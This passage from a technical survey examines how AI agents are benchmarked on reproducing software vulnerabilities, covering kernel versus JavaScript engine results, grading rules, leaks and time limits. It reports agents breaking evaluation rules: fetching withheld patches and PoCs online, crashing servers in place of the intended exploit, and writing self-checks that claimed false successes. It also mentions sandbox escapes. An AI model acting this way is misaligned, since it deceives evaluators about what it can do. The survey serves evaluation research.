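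In some of these failures, the agent may have triggered the bug without getting credit for it. Bugs in the JIT compiler rarely caused a crash in this benchmark because they make the compiler produce the wrong code, which neither a sanitizer nor a comparison of crashes before and after the patch will necessarily reveal.

### How a program enters the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Programs use it through system calls, which are requests such as opening a file or sending data over a network. A PoC for a kernel bug is often a small program that makes several of these calls in the right order. Because the documentation describes what each call does, the program can request many of the necessary steps directly, whereas a script that targets an interpreter can only create conditions in which the engine is likely to take them.

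The difference is one of degree. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch-to-PoC* that the kernel also keeps a lot of internal state, that most of its bugs need several system calls to trigger, and that its parts expect very different kinds of input. The kernel also does many things at once, so some of its bugs are race conditions, which appear only if two operations overlap in a particular way. Someone writing a proof-of-concept can't learn from the documentation how to make that happen reliably.

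Many researchers expected the kernel to be too hard for language models. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, only one team solved the Linux kernel challenge in the semi-final, and the final had no kernel challenges.

### The same benchmark on two engines and a kernel

SEC-bench Pro allows a more direct comparison. The revised 2026 version, by Lee and colleagues, contains 344 past vulnerabilities in V8, SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. An agent has 90 minutes per task to produce a PoC. It receives the area of the source code to examine and the type of error to look for, but not the root cause.

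An agent therefore has to find the bug as well as trigger it, and a low score could come from failing at either. It also has less information than in CyberGym, which supplies a description of the bug. There is also no fuzzing harness that passes bytes straight to one component. For the browser engines, the agent has to write a script and run it through the whole engine.

Lee and colleagues accepted only vulnerabilities with a working PoC and a linked fix, so every task has a known solution. The first version of the benchmark had 103 V8 tasks. Google had paid the finders of 86 of those bugs a total of $1.54 million, or about $18,000 per bug.

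That first version had 183 tasks, all in the two browser engines, and scores on it were lower. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the first version with that model's successor on the revised one.

| Target | GPT-5.4, first version | GPT-5.5, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| SpiderMonkey | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| Linux kernel | no tasks | 77.4% |
| All tasks | 28.4% | 58.4% |

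The overall scores aren't comparable, because the published rates imply that kernel tasks make up roughly 40% of the revised version. GPT-5.5 still solved fewer than half of the tasks in the browser engines. The improvement on those engines is large, though changes to the benchmark may account for some of it. On SpiderMonkey, the improvement is smaller when measured against the best earlier result, 38.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

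Three open-weight models each solved under 4% of the tasks in the revised version. The tasks clearly separate strong models from weak ones. For the same model, the solve rate also differs by about 30 percentage points between the kernel and either browser engine.

### What the rejected attempts looked like

In the revised version, more than 95% of the rejected attempts on the browser engines either caused no crash or stopped on an ordinary script error, the kind a misspelled variable name can produce. This percentage pools all the agents, so it mostly reflects those that submitted the most attempts. In the first version, Lee and colleagues gave separate figures for two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

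| Agent and target | Rejected attempts | No crash | Ordinary script error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, V8 | 1,592 | 74.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Code, SpiderMonkey | 3,814 | 89.5% | 9.1% |
| Codex, V8 | 42 | 40.5% | 31.0% |
| Codex, SpiderMonkey | 26 | 42.3% | 19.2% |

The two failure types cover nearly all of Claude Code's rejected attempts but only about 60% to 70% of Codex's. Codex tried most of its ideas privately and kept few, producing 82 PoC files for the 103 V8 tasks compared with Claude Code's 1,646. Codex's wrong submissions were more likely than Claude Code's to be scripts that crashed both the vulnerable and patched versions of the engine.

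Lee and colleagues say the scripts that caused no crash look plausible but never reach the targeted code. ExploitBench suggests this can't be the whole explanation, because its agents reached the right code and often still failed to trigger the bug. But those agents had the patch to guide them, and agents without it probably miss the code more often.

In some runs, the agent understood the bug but still couldn't trigger it. Codex alone solved 17 of the V8 tasks. Claude Code submitted 329 scripts for those tasks, and 283 of them caused no crash. In one task, it identified the exact flaw in the source code, but none of its 53 scripts put the engine in the state needed to trigger it.

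The opposite happened on SpiderMonkey, where Claude Code alone solved 20 tasks. Codex submitted nothing for 18 of them, after wrongly concluding from the source code that a script couldn't reach the bug under the test's settings. Claude Code eventually found a way to reach it through many speculative attempts. At least one of the two agents solved 37.9% of the V8 tasks and 48.8% of the SpiderMonkey tasks.

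Failed runs also used more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Code's failed runs on V8 averaged 55.6 million tokens, compared with 18.8 million for its successful ones. For the other combinations of agent and engine, failed runs used 1.6 to 1.9 times as many tokens as successful ones. Lee and colleagues interpret long runs as a sign of failure rather than deeper analysis. But some difference would appear even if the extra work were useful, because an agent can stop once it succeeds and may otherwise continue until its time is up.

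### One hundred Linux kernel vulnerabilities

Pu and colleagues studied the kernel in more detail by building an agent, K-Repro, and testing it on 100 vulnerabilities from kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards people who demonstrate working attacks on the Linux kernel. All 100 were therefore known to be triggerable. For each case, K-Repro received the patch that fixed the bug, rather than a bug report, and a prebuilt copy of the vulnerable kernel. It had no internet access and up to ten hours per case.

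With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, K-Repro reproduced 56 of the 100 vulnerabilities in a single run. An average attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4.02. A second run under the same conditions reproduced 52, and the two runs together reproduced 63. Retrying the remaining failures raised the total to only 64. With the weaker GPT-5.1 Codex, K-Repro reproduced 47 in a single run.

Memorized answers probably contributed little. The stronger model reproduced 58.6% of the vulnerabilities patched before its training data ended and 52.4% of those patched later, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

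The stronger model reproduced only seven of the 24 race conditions (29.2%), compared with 49 of the other 76 vulnerabilities (64.5%). Among those 76, K-Repro reproduced 13 of the 15 out-of-bounds errors but only 36 of the 60 use-after-free or double-free bugs. To trigger these bugs, the agent has to arrange when the kernel creates, releases and reuses a piece of memory. The type of memory error made much less difference in CyberGym, where one file usually triggers the bug.

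Pu and colleagues then removed one kind of help at a time. A commit message is the developer's note that accompanies a code change.

| What K-Repro had to do without | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 47% |
| Commit message | 39% | 36% |
| Command-line tools for particular parts of the kernel | 46% | 50% |
| General advice on how to investigate | 50% | 46% |
| Debugger | 55% | 47% |

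Removing the commit message was the only change that clearly lowered both models' performance. The message helped even without instructions. In 79 of the 100 cases, it acknowledged that something could trigger the problem but gave no steps, and removing it lowered the stronger model's success rate on those cases by 19 percentage points. In the 13 cases where the message didn't acknowledge a bug, removing it didn't change the total number of successes.

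Without the command-line tools, the agents read more source code and wrote programs that made the same requests to the kernel directly. The stronger model's ten-point drop may be partly due to chance, since two identical runs had differed by four points and the weaker model improved slightly.

The debugger's small effect is more surprising, because the 2025 SEC-bench paper had described interactive debugging as essential for producing PoCs. K-Repro mostly used the debugger to confirm conclusions it had already reached. With the stronger model, it set breakpoints, where the debugger pauses the kernel, in 62 cases. It reached at least one breakpoint in 59 of those cases, including all 29 that failed. As with V8, the agents could usually reach the code they had chosen to examine.

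Pu and colleagues looked for the causes of failure in 13 cases that K-Repro did not solve under any conditions and for which a human expert had published an explanation. Three failed because of the test environment, and two because the agent couldn't get the timing of a race condition right. In the other eight, the agent had misunderstood the bug. In one of these, it kept trying to damage the type of object mentioned in the patch and its message, but the damage occurred in a related type that neither mentioned.

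For race conditions, Pu and colleagues suggest combining language models with fuzzing. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel. An agent directed a fuzzer towards a group of related functions, and the fuzzer eventually triggered a race condition that would otherwise have been very hard to hit. The agent then read the crash report, worked out that a race was the likely cause and wrote a PoC to confirm it. Unlike K-Repro, it already knew by then that the bug was real and had a record of one occurrence.

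### Special knowledge and indirect control

The SEC-bench paper attributed PHP's low success rate partly to the deep knowledge its interpreter requires. The results for mruby and njs had already cast doubt on this explanation, and the kernel results add to that doubt. The kernel also takes specialized knowledge to understand, yet GPT-5.5 solved more than three quarters of the kernel tasks.

Much of the knowledge about JavaScript engines is also written down. Wong and colleagues note that V8's source code contains more than 33,000 debug assertions, which are statements of what its developers expect to be true at a given point. They had a language model use these, together with comments and old bug reports, to choose which internal conditions a fuzzer should monitor. The fuzzer then found 68 new bugs in six engines. The model could evidently extract useful knowledge about the engines' internals,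 but the fuzzer produced the scripts that triggered the bugs.

Agents' indirect control of program state explains the gap between the targets better than missing knowledge does. An agent may know which state the engine has to be in but not which script will produce it, as Claude Code's 53 failed scripts show. But in most of the unsolved kernel cases that Pu and colleagues examined, the agent failed because it misunderstood the bug.

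Results for the later step from PoC to exploit are consistent with this. In ExploitGym, where the agent starts with an input that triggers the bug, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 exploited 27 of the 185 V8 vulnerabilities (14.6%) and 22 of the 193 in the kernel (11.4%). The kernel was no longer the easier target when the trigger was supplied. This is only indirect evidence, because the two benchmarks use different bugs and the engine and the kernel have different defences. Producing the trigger is also a large part of the work in the kernel. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* that supplying a PoC raised the best agent's success from 14 to 23 of 25 Linux exploit tasks.

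Some of the gap in SEC-bench Pro may come from the choice of bugs. When Pu and colleagues ran K-Repro on 85 kernel bugs that a fuzzer had found, its success rate was 67.1%, compared with 56% on the kernelCTF set, which has many more complex race conditions. Public documentation may matter too. Pu and colleagues think K-Repro did about equally well across the parts of the kernel that kernelCTF covers because attackers and researchers have written so much about all of them.

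The 2025 explanation also has to account for how quickly scores have changed. SEC-bench's exploiter rarely succeeded on PHP, even with bug reports. A year later, GPT-5.5 solved 44% to 48% of the tasks in V8 and SpiderMonkey without a report. Language models can evidently understand an interpreter's internals, but interpreters remain a much harder target than the kernel for the same model.

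## How grading, leaks and limits change the measured success rate

GPT-5.5 solved 49 of the 103 V8 tasks in SEC-bench Pro, a rate of 47.6%. Under other grading rules, the same run would have scored 56.3% or 17.5%. A published solve rate depends on the agent's ability and on the test's rules about which crashes count, what the agent can look up, how long it can work and what permissions its PoC has.

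### One run, three scores

The 49 are the tasks in which Lee and colleagues confirmed that a PoC triggered the intended bug. They also graded the same PoCs by two simpler rules. The loose rule counts any crash in the vulnerable version, and GPT-5.5 passed 58 tasks under it. The strict rule, a form of the before-and-after test, also requires the patched version to exit normally, and GPT-5.5 passed only 18.

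| Target and model | Tasks | Any crash | Intended bug confirmed | Strict before-and-after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, GPT-5.5 | 103 | 58 | 49 | 18 |
| V8, Claude Opus 4.6 | 103 | 42 | 23 | 17 |
| SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 | 104 | 68 | 46 | 40 |
| SpiderMonkey, Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 34 | 29 | 22 |
| Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 | 137 | 116 | 106 | 52 |
| Linux kernel, Claude Opus 4.6 | 137 | 64 | 54 | 37 |

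The grading rule can hide a large difference between models. On V8, GPT-5.5 triggered the intended bug in more than twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6, but they scored almost the same under the strict rule.

The loose rule overcounts because a large program can crash in many ways. In one V8 task, which called for a memory error, GPT-5.5's script instead made the engine abort at code that should never run. The patched version aborted in the same way, so the script had probably triggered a different bug. Of the V8 crashes that the loose rule counted, nine of GPT-5.5's 58 were wrong, compared with 19 of Opus 4.6's 42. This fits Lee and colleagues' view that the rule favors weaker agents. On SpiderMonkey, however, the pattern reversed, with 22 of GPT-5.5's 68 crashes wrong and only five of Opus 4.6's 34. Because the share of wrong crashes varies with both the agent and the engine, applying the same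 discount to every score would not correct them.

The strict rule undercounts valid PoCs for three reasons. First, the patched program may stop with an error. If the patched Ladle reads the soup file, detects the cancelled onion and stops with an error message, the bug is gone, but the rule rejects the soup file because Ladle didn't exit normally. Second, the rule rejects a PoC if the patched version can't finish for an unrelated reason, such as a lack of memory. Third, the patch may be incomplete, so that the soup file gets past the repaired line and crashes Ladle at a similar mistake further on. With one kernel vulnerability from 2023, a valid PoC still crashed the patched kernel through a closely related bug, although the latest kernel handled it safely.

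The agents had 464 confirmed successes across six models and three targets, and the strict rule rejected 204 of them (44%). Some of the answers it accepted were wrong, including six of the 17 from Opus 4.6 on V8.

This version of the rule is stricter than the CyberGym paper's, which requires only that the sanitizer find no crash after the patch. Even some of SEC-bench Pro's reference PoCs might fail it, because Lee and colleagues accepted tasks in which the patched program stops the reference PoC with a controlled error. The drop from 49 to 18 is therefore a poor guide to how much CyberGym undercounts.

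### A language model as the grader

Lee and colleagues' own grader runs each PoC on the vulnerable version, the patched version and the latest version. A language model then reads the output and decides whether the crash has the right type and location, and whether the other two runs indicate a different bug.

This grader accepted 455 results as successes, of which 451 were correct, and missed 13 real successes. Its precision (the share of accepted results that were correct) was 99.1%, and its recall (the share of real successes that it accepted) was 97.2%. It made no errors on the browser engines, where crash reports usually name an exact file and line. All 17 errors were on the kernel, and Lee and colleagues corrected them by hand before calculating the final solve rates.

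A fixed rule still accepted many invalid PoCs when it included the latest version. Lee and colleagues tried one that accepts a PoC if it crashes the vulnerable version and either of the other two versions exits normally. It produced 61 false positives, compared with the model's four.

The accuracy figures depend on the researchers' own labels. They inspected every PoC that the model accepted and the 132 rejected ones that had crashed the vulnerable version, which covers nearly every case where the model could have been wrong. But people who start from a model's verdict may be inclined to agree with it, and the test covers only three targets, all with detailed crash reports.

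### Crashes in the patched version

Wang and colleagues had already seen in CyberGym that a crash after the patch can mean several things. The PoCs from their evaluation caused 759 crashes on patched versions, across 60 projects. The PoCs that caused these crashes all fail the before-and-after test.

When run on the latest versions of the programs, 35 of the 759 PoCs still caused crashes. After duplicates were removed, these crashes revealed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, which had existed for at least 969 days on average. Although the agents had failed their assigned task, they found vulnerabilities that the maintainers needed to know about.

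Wang and colleagues also checked whether any crashes in patched versions resembled the original bug. They compared sanitizer reports, inspected the closest matches, and found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects. In these cases the agent had reached the intended bug by a route the developers had missed, so the rule would have counted its PoC as a failure. They then replaced these patched versions with later ones that fully fixed the bugs. Their search would have missed any incomplete patch whose crash looked very different from the original.

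Ding and Wu later found signs that the problem was more common. In their audit of CyberGym's materials, 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%) had some inconsistency. In the largest group, 205 tasks, the patched version still contained a bug matching the description. In 178 of these, the original fix appeared to be incomplete. The audit relied mostly on reading code, so some of these leftover bugs may be impossible to trigger.

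They also checked which bug each of GLM-5.3's final PoCs had triggered.

| Result of the before-and-after test | Intended bug | Another bug | Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1,187 | 89 | 10 | 1,286 |
| Crashed both versions | 20 | 124 | 5 | 149 |
| No crash, or no PoC submitted | – | – | – | 72 |

Counting only the 1,187 PoCs that passed the test and triggered the intended bug lowers GLM-5.3's solve rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Adding the 20 that triggered it but failed the test raises the rate to 80.1%. In this run the test wrongly accepted more PoCs than it wrongly rejected, the opposite of the strict rule's results on V8. One likely reason is that a CyberGym harness normally exits without an error on a harmless file, whereas a JavaScript engine often ends a harmless script with an ordinary error.

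A PoC for the wrong bug can pass because the patched version may include other fixes. In one task, the intended bug is in the code that HarfBuzz, a library for displaying text, uses for one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's file crashed the code for a different font format. The patch in the task materials doesn't touch that code, but the patched version also included an unrelated fix to it, so the crash disappeared and the PoC passed.

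Not all of the 89 are the agent's fault. In the 110 tasks whose description and patch point to the wrong bug, 28 of the 70 passing PoCs triggered another bug, and the agent may have followed the description. Even in tasks with no known inconsistency, 39 of 1,052 passing PoCs (3.7%) triggered another bug.

These corrections are provisional. Ding and Wu matched many crashes automatically by type and location, and had a language model judge nearly all the rest. Nobody has independently checked the verdicts, which cover one run of one model.

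### Success checks inside the PoC

Some systems put the success check in the PoC script itself, for example as a line that prints "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED". Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, tested how reliable such checks are, using 102 cases that an earlier project had produced with language models. That project had marked 71 of them as successful.

In 58 of the 102 cases (56.9%), the script contained a different CVE identifier from the one in its folder's name. Some of these mismatches may only be labelling mistakes, but one folder named after a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, contained a script that tested a different TensorFlow flaw. A script like this can work and still not reproduce the vulnerability the folder is named after.

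Chen then looked for a signal, such as a crash or a success message, and reran the scripts on patched builds. The result was clear in 30 cases, and the signal still appeared in 20 of them. Chen also replaced the triggering input with a harmless one in 19 cases. The signal still appeared in seven of these and disappeared in nine, and the other three were inconclusive.

The next table compares the scripts' own checks with the results on the patched builds.

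| Built-in check | Signal gone after the patch | Signal still there |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success | 6 | 11 |
| Did not report success | 4 | 9 |

If a signal that disappears counts as genuine, the checks reported success for six of the ten genuine reproductions, a sensitivity of 60%. They correctly reported no success in nine of the other 20 cases, a specificity of 45%. This means 11 of the 17 reported successes were apparently false. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity.

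Some scripts only imitated the vulnerability. One crashed the encryption library OpenSSL by calling a function incorrectly, which also crashes the patched version. A comment in the script described this as simulating the vulnerability. Other checks missed real successes. In a case involving the Log4j logging library, the attack worked, but the check looked for a file that the attack never created.

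The 20 persistent signals may overstate the problem. The software came from old Linux releases that no longer receive updates, and some of the supposedly patched builds contained no fix, so the signal should have persisted in them. Chen calls the results exploratory, and they cover only one collection. They are still a reason for caution about CVE-GENIE's 51% success rate, because that system also wrote its own checks.

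A separate checking program can have gaps too. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched logs of earlier evaluations for cheating. In at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal runs of CVE-Bench, an agent succeeded by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The published CVE-Bench lists taking the site offline among its accepted results, so whether this is cheating depends on what the evaluator meant to measure.

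### Memorized answers

All these benchmarks use public vulnerabilities, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them or even the PoCs. Researchers usually test for this by comparing the model's success rates on vulnerabilities from before and after its training cutoff. If memorization helps, the rate should be higher on the older ones.

In the SEC-bench test, Lee and colleagues gave two old models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 15 cases from before the cutoff and 15 from after it. On the PoC task, GPT-4o solved one of the older cases and none of the newer ones, and Haiku solved none. Across PoCs and patches together, the difference between older and newer cases was not significant (p = 0.27), but the test was small and the models solved too few PoC cases to provide much evidence either way.

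In CyberGym's much larger test, Wang and colleagues compared four models on all 1,507 tasks, of which between 88 and 142 dated from after the cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and o4-mini did slightly better on the newer tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the newer ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11 or 0.13, depending on the test).

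Memorization therefore probably did little to raise the 2025 scores, although the GPT-4.1 result is consistent with a moderate effect. The test will be hard to repeat with current models. CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from April 2025, so the benchmark has no newer tasks for comparison when a model's training data ends after that.

### Answers found online

Comparing the dates of a benchmark and a model can't show whether an agent looked up the answer online during the test, which CAISI points out can happen even if the benchmark is newer. An agent may also find the answer without the internet. In one of CAISI's evaluations, the designers had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file that agents could read.

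SEC-bench Pro gives direct evidence of online leaks. In earlier runs on the kernel tasks, Codex could reach the internet through its search tool and ordinary shell commands. Lee and colleagues read the records and found it had retrieved material the benchmark was supposed to withhold. In one task it opened the code change that fixed the bug, and in another it downloaded the patch. Codex with GPT-5.4 also downloaded the original PoC for a vulnerability from 2022.

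| Model | Earlier runs, online | Final runs, offline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 122 of 137 | 106 of 137 |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 of 137 | 72 of 137 |

The drop was twice as large for the weaker model. But Lee and colleagues also changed the grading and the permissions between the two sets of runs, so these numbers don't show how much internet access alone affected the success rate. Isolating that effect would require runs that differ only in internet access, although the download records do prove that leaks occurred.

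Other benchmarks may have the same problem. Many of CyberGym's vulnerabilities come from a public collection that includes working PoCs. The CyberGym agent that examined an image file installed a viewer during its task, so it apparently had some network access. The low scores of 2025 suggest that agents rarely found these PoCs then, but stronger agents may find them more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it tested sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut, and searching the internet for solutions was a common one.

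### Time limits and the number of tries

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 22.3% of the 103 V8 tasks in SEC-bench Pro, but it ran out of time on 67 of them. It solved 61.1% of the 36 it finished within the 90-minute limit. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on only one V8 task, so excluding that task barely raises its success rate, from 47.6% to 48.0%. Opus 4.6 solved 39.4% of all kernel tasks and 91.2% of those it finished.

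This measure misleadingly puts Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5 on all three targets. Agents can stop once they succeed, so the finished tasks include an unusually high share of successes, and probably of easy bugs. GPT-5.5's finished tasks, however, include nearly all the hard ones. With more time, Opus 4.6 would probably have scored above 22.3% on V8, but the 61.1% doesn't show how far above.

Lee and colleagues use the success rate across all tasks as their main result because every agent had the same 90 minutes. With a time limit, the success rate also depends on how quickly the company running the model returns its answers, which has nothing to do with the agent's skill. A limit on steps or cost avoids this but favours agents that do more in each step or use cheaper models.

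Limits also vary between published scores on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues allowed 100 steps per task in CyberGym, Ding and Wu allowed four hours with no limit on steps, and *CyberFactory* (2026) allowed one hour. These differences may explain some of the rise from Claude Sonnet 4's 17.9% to GLM-5.3's 85.3%, since nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4's runs ended close to the step limit without success, but the rise is far too large for them to explain all of it.

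The measured success rate also depends on how many PoCs an agent can submit. Ding and Wu graded only the final file for each task, whereas SEC-bench Pro counts a task as solved if any of the agent's PoCs works. GPT-5.5 would have lost little under a one-file rule, because it solved 48 of its 49 V8 tasks with a single PoC. Opus 4.6 might often have picked the wrong file, because it left 927 PoCs across the V8 tasks, compared with GPT-5.5's 100.

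### Permissions and refusals

A kernel bug is more serious if an ordinary user can trigger it than if it requires root, the account with full control of the system. According to Lee and colleagues, an ordinary user can trigger 98 of the 137 kernel vulnerabilities in SEC-bench Pro. When a test runs every PoC as root, an agent can get credit for solving an easier version of these tasks.

Lee and colleagues measured this by taking PoCs that had succeeded as root and rerunning them as an ordinary user. Of GPT-5.5's 73 successes on these vulnerabilities, 49 no longer worked, and 43 of GPT-5.4's 46 also failed. The agents could often write PoCs that worked without root when the test required it. In the final runs, where the grader enforced the right permissions, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of the 98 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 48.

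Safety refusals also lower scores and can keep a model out of a comparison. Lee and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 because safeguards blocked the newer Claude models in their setup, so their results don't show what the strongest Claude models of the time could do.

### Which errors make the PoC step look harder or easier

The PoC step looks harder than it is when the grader rejects valid PoCs, the description points to the wrong bug, or the agent runs out of time or refuses the task. It looks easier than it is when the grader accepts a crash from another bug, the agent finds the answer online, or the PoC runs with permissions it shouldn't need.

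Grading errors alone are unlikely to explain why the best agent on SEC-bench produced PoCs for 36 of the 200 cases but patches for 68. To close that gap, the grader would have had to reject 32 valid PoCs, almost as many as the 36 it accepted. The strict rule made errors on that scale on V8, but mostly because of what happened in the patched version. SEC-bench checks PoCs only on the vulnerable version, so it can't make those errors. Lee and colleagues don't report how often SEC-bench's check rejected a valid PoC.

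Some errors change the success rates for both patching and writing PoCs, so their effect on the ranking depends on which rate they change more. A leaked patch raises both rates, but it makes PoCs look harder by comparison because it is the complete answer to a patching task and only a clue to writing a PoC. Lenient grading of patches also makes PoCs look harder. A leaked PoC makes them look easier, since patching agents in SEC-bench already have one.

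SEC-bench's spending limits probably widened the gap too, since they restricted PoC attempts more than patching attempts.

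## Whether reproduction is still the hardest step in 2026

In 2025, the best agents produced a working PoC for about a fifth of the tasks in SEC-bench and CyberGym. By mid-2026, the best agents solved more than four fifths of CyberGym's tasks. But agents have become better at patching too, so higher PoC scores alone don't show that reproduction is no longer the hardest step.

### Reproduction scores since the first papers

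CyberGym gives the longest record, because researchers and companies have kept using it.

| Model | Year | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 2025 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 81.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 83.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2026 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 2026 | 85.6% |

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives the scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests and is meant for approved security workers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* lists the scores for GPT-5.4 and Mythos 5. The GPT-5 score covers only 300 tasks, and the scaffolds and limits varied.

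CyberGym can no longer reliably separate the best models. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by 3.8 percentage points, or about 57 tasks, which is fewer than the 89 tasks that GLM-5.3 passed by triggering the wrong bug.

Researchers have also started to use agents for this step when they build benchmarks. Some of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues wanted for ExploitGym had no triggering input, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write the PoCs and checked each one by hand. A year earlier, SEC-bench's exploiter had failed at a similar stage in most cases, but the ExploitGym paper doesn't report how often Opus 4.6 failed.

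Anthropic released its newest models in November 2026. The company says Mythos 5.2 is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Discovering a vulnerability is a different task from reproducing one that someone has already reported.

### Three scores for GPT-5.5 on SEC-bench Pro

SEC-bench Pro is harder than CyberGym, and scores on it are still rising. OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, scored 71.2%, and 74.3% with four agents working in parallel.

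The same announcement gives GPT-5.5 a score of 45.8%, while Lee and colleagues measured 58.4%. The scores probably differ because OpenAI left out the Linux kernel, as the benchmark's first version did, though OpenAI doesn't say which tasks it used. In the run by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 95 of the 207 tasks in the two browser engines, or 45.9%, which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure.

If this is right, the 71.2% also covers only the browser engines, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by about 25 percentage points on the harder targets. Comparing 71.2% with the paper's 58.4% would make the improvement look about half as large.

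It is harder to explain why OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 63.1% in its *Daybreak* announcement, 17 days before it published the 45.8%. More lenient grading could produce a gap of this size. If Lee and colleagues had counted every crash as a success, GPT-5.5 would have scored 60.9% on the browser engines and 70.3% overall. More time or more attempts could also have raised the score.

GPT-5.5 also scored higher on ExploitGym in the June announcement (25.95%) than in the July one (15.1%). The test conditions probably differed in some general way, so scores from one announcement shouldn't be compared with scores from the other.

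### Exploiting and patching the same vulnerabilities

Scores from separate benchmarks can't show which step is harder, because the bugs differ. Testing agents on both steps with the same bugs gives a better comparison. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) did this with 40 vulnerabilities from 25 software systems. Each had earned its finder a reward of $10 to $30,485.

| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
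|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Three custom agents | 40.0% to 67.5% | 45.0% to 60.0% |

Codex CLI and Claude Code, both commercial coding products, did much better at patching than at exploiting. The custom agents had no such imbalance. Claude Code's exploit score falls within the custom agents' range, so its imbalance comes from stronger patching rather than weaker exploiting. Part of patching's lead in 2025 may therefore have come from tools designed for editing code.

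In this study, an "exploit" is close to a PoC for a web flaw. In one example, any user of a web platform could delete another user's project. The agent received the details of the flaw, a login and the project's identifier, and had to delete the project. In the patching task, a successful agent fixed the flaw by adding one condition to a database query.

The rule for patches was stricter than SEC-bench's. A patch had to stop the exploit, and the system had to keep passing checks of its code and running services. Lenient grading alone therefore can't explain the two products' patching scores. But with only 40 tasks, each one moves a score by 2.5 percentage points, and these agents are now old.

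### Finding, triggering and patching without a bug report

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *CyberGym-E2E*, with newer models and many more bugs. They collected 920 memory-safety vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. In the patch-only setting, an agent received a working PoC and the crash log. In the end-to-end setting, it received only the source code and a way to build it, so it had to find a bug, write a PoC and fix the bug. Each run was limited to 90 minutes and $10, except in the last row of the table.

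| Model | Patch only | Caused any crash | Also patched that crash and passed tests | Also fixed the original bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Every model did better at patching than at causing a crash. When GPT-5.4 caused a crash, it then produced an acceptable patch 97% of the time. The bugs an agent can find for itself are probably easier than average, so this rate would likely be lower across all 920 bugs.

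The low crash rates don't show that reproduction is hard, because the agents had no report to reproduce. Shi and colleagues identify discovery as the main bottleneck. The crash test was also lenient in one respect, since any sanitizer crash counted. The last column shows that most successful runs fixed a different bug from the one the researchers had in mind, or at least left the original PoC working. (The paper's account of typical successful runs mentions agents reading a vulnerability description, although its rules say that they received none.)

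GPT-5.4's scores allow a rough estimate for reproduction alone. It solved 79.0% of the CyberGym tasks, where agents do get a description, and patched 87.1% of the bugs here. Both benchmarks draw on bugs from OSS-Fuzz and share some data. The scaffolds, limits and exact tasks differ, so the eight-percentage-point gap is only approximate. It is still small compared with the gap in SEC-bench's 2025 results, where the best agent's success rate for patches was nearly twice its rate for PoCs.

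Removing the cost limit raised the rate at which Opus 4.6 found and triggered bugs by almost 27 percentage points, but raised its patching rate by less than two. A tight budget will therefore make finding and triggering bugs look much harder relative to patching, which supports the suspicion that SEC-bench's limit of $1.50 per case widened the gap between them.

Better feedback helped too, though less. On an earlier set of 615 tasks, Shi and colleagues gave two older models a second attempt at the tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what went wrong. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's end-to-end success rate from 34.1% to 41.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. Without this guidance, agents that failed once usually repeated their mistakes.

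### Stricter tests for patches

All of these comparisons depend on what counts as a patch, and agents can now pass nearly all the patching tasks under SEC-bench's lenient rule. *PatchBench* reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the patching tasks in an enlarged SEC-bench with 300 cases. In 2025, the best agent passed 34.0% of the original 200.

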